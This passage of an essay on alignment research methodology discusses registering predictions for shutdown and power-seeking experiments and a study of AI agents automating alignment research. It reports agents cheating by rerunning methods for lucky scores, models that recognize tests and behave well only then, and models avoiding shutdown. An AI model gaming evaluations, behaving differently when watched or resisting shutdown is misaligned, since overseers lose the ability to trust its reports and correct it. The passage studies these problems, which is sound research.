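Cifuentes also dropped the assumption that the agent sees the whole state, but this changes what the conclusion means. The goals still refer to the true state, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. In the proof, the best strategy after the first choice is to move around at random until the required events have happened. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the result could fail, because an agent that observes nothing could do as well as possible without knowing anything about its environment. Weakening an assumption can therefore make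 a theorem less interesting even if every symbol of its conclusion stays the same.

### Predictions that rival explanations don't share

The effective horizon also made it possible to test competing theories against each other. Reward shaping adds small rewards along the way to a goal without changing which policy is optimal. Three of the five measures in the earlier comparison ignore the reward function, so they imply that shaping won't affect training time. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of their 33 grid puzzles and trained PPO and DQN on them.

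The changes that the effective horizon predicted had a correlation with the actual changes of 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. This is evidence against the three measures that imply no change. But the measure of how far ahead rewards matter also depends on the reward function, and its correlations were 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN, so it did worse than the effective horizon for PPO but better for DQN.

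The effective horizon had some success at ranking the effects of shaping, but it was worse than a guess of "no change" at predicting their size. For PPO, its predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.3 for the guess. For DQN, the factors were 12 and 1.9. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the effective horizon as accurate for both algorithms. A standard written down before the experiment would have settled whether to judge it on ranking or on size.

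Registration matters even more for the power-seeking theorems, because theorists can apply them in several ways. The off state gives its reward at every step in Turner and colleagues' model, but only once in Krakovna and Kramar's. Someone who already knew an experiment's result could choose whichever version fitted it.

An experimenter could instead build this difference into the test with shuffled points. Suppose the game lasts ten rounds and awards 10, 5 and 1 points to being off and two lasting tasks, with 50 runs for each of the six orders. In one version, being off earns its points once, while the tasks earn theirs every round. In the other, all three earn points every round. The experimenter could register these predictions:

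| What the model does | Shutdowns in 300 runs if off pays once | Shutdowns if off pays every round |
|---|---|---|
| Compares total points | 0 | 100 |
| Always obeys shutdown requests | 300 | 300 |
| Always finishes the task | 0 | 0 |

The first row uses the same arithmetic as the delivery robot's rewards of 10, 5 and 1. A habit of obeying or finishing tasks gives no reason to expect the number of shutdowns to change between versions. The experimenter should also register what would count as failure, such as fewer than 50 or more than 150 shutdowns in the second version.

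A successful prediction would show that a goal in the prompt can redirect the model's choice about shutdown, as the theorems require, but not that training had given the model a goal of its own. The rival explanations must also predict different results. Writing a prediction down can't ensure that they do, as Turner's predictions about the maze-solving network showed.

### What AI researchers can already run

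An AI system could carry out most of an experiment like this once someone had fixed the prompts, the scoring and the number of runs. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents the harder job of inventing training methods to reduce ten kinds of misbehavior that existing benchmarks measure, including deception, sycophancy and power-seeking.

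For each of ten kinds of misbehavior, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about half an hour and received its scores. It then posted the result where the other agents could build on it. A separate program disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. For all ten kinds, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

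Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the ten problems, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison is biased toward the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores. But the agents cost about \$4 an hour, and a person \$150. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results.

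In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the unfinished Opus scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

A monitor confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent reran the same method hoping to get a better score by chance, which registration is meant to prevent. Chen and colleagues required each agent to describe its method in a short paper, which they froze before the agent saw any results. This stops an agent from changing its description afterwards, but the papers didn't have to predict a result, so they couldn't turn out to be wrong in the way a registered prediction can.

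This study is good evidence that AI could do much of the work described above. An AI agent could list the states of a small environment, train networks on permuted rewards, run the game with 300 trials or estimate a door's chances from a robot's bets. If proofs were also automated, both the theorem and the experiment would take little human effort.

### Judging what a measurement shows

The power-seeking part of the same study is an example of what would remain. Its benchmarks penalize models for covert or harmful actions taken for "a gratuitous advantage", mostly in text-based adventure games, and the unseen benchmark consists of more games from the same collection. The power-seeking theorems, however, are about advantages that help an agent achieve its goal. A model could learn not to seek power gratuitously in these games and still avoid a shutdown that would interrupt its work. It is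 easy to verify that a score has improved, but someone has to decide whether the improvement is evidence about the woman's model.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this kind of decision is the main obstacle to automating alignment research. They call a task crisp if experts can verify the answer and reliably agree on it, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task has no clear standard of success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are dangerous because human judgment about them is systematically wrong, so training an AI on human approval would teach it to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

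Their first main example is deciding what a measurement implies about the thing we care about, since nobody can safely put a powerful system in a position to do serious harm and see what happens. The second is combining several pieces of evidence that might share a flaw. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If the tests are independent, all five miss it with probability $0.1^5$, or one in 100,000. Now suppose there is a 5% chance that the model recognizes this whole style of test and behaves well in all of them. Each test could still have a 10% chance of missing the problem, but all five would miss it about one time in 20. The estimate for each test would be correct, but the combined estimate that assumed independence would be too low by a factor of 5,000.

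Using AI models as researchers may make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues point out that copies of a model share weights and training data, so they are likely to share mistakes, and that these may be unlike the mistakes a person would make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. In Chen and colleagues' study, models from one family, Claude, did the research, approved the code, conducted the open-ended audits and judged the answers.

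Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not extend to work that is hard to supervise. They chose problems where a method's success is measured by a benchmark rather than a person's opinion, but people still had to choose the benchmarks and interpret them. The study's check on general abilities would usually catch only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten selected methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, but all ten passed the check. Chen and colleagues say the check "rules out a collapse" but doesn't certify that abilities are unchanged. A reader who saw only the word "preserved" could easily miss that distinction.

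The philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful. He thinks much alignment research is empirical and resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Conceptual research is harder to evaluate, because often people can only do so by thinking about it, and they disagree about which existing work is good. He proposes automating empirical and formal work first, where experiments or proofs provide feedback. Researchers could then use the automated labor to improve and test methods for evaluating conceptual work.

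Under this division, training a network on permuted rewards is empirical and deciding what "has a goal" should mean is conceptual. Judging whether the training results bear on that decision is harder to classify. Bowkis and colleagues would reply that even routine experiments involve such judgments, including which behaviors to look for and how to interpret a transcript. They also argue that scientists can usually correct their mistakes by trying again, but that a company might deploy a powerful AI wrongly judged to be safe before anyone noticed the mistake.

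That argument is strongest for the final decision to trust a system, and much weaker for research on modelling assumptions. For example, two years after Laidlaw and colleagues proposed the effective horizon, Conserva and colleagues showed that it misses much of what makes pictures hard for a network, and the gap had harmed nobody in the meantime. Carlsmith's plan seems reasonable for such research, where AI can greatly speed up the cycle of proposal and correction.

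Researchers could also test an AI's judgment on cases with known answers. They could train small networks in environments where they had computed every optimal policy, make only some of the networks retargetable, and ask an AI to identify those by experiment. An AI that often failed would be unfit to judge the woman's model. If it succeeded, she would still have to decide how far that result applies to a language model with access to her company's email, which Bowkis and colleagues would count as a judgment that is hard to supervise.
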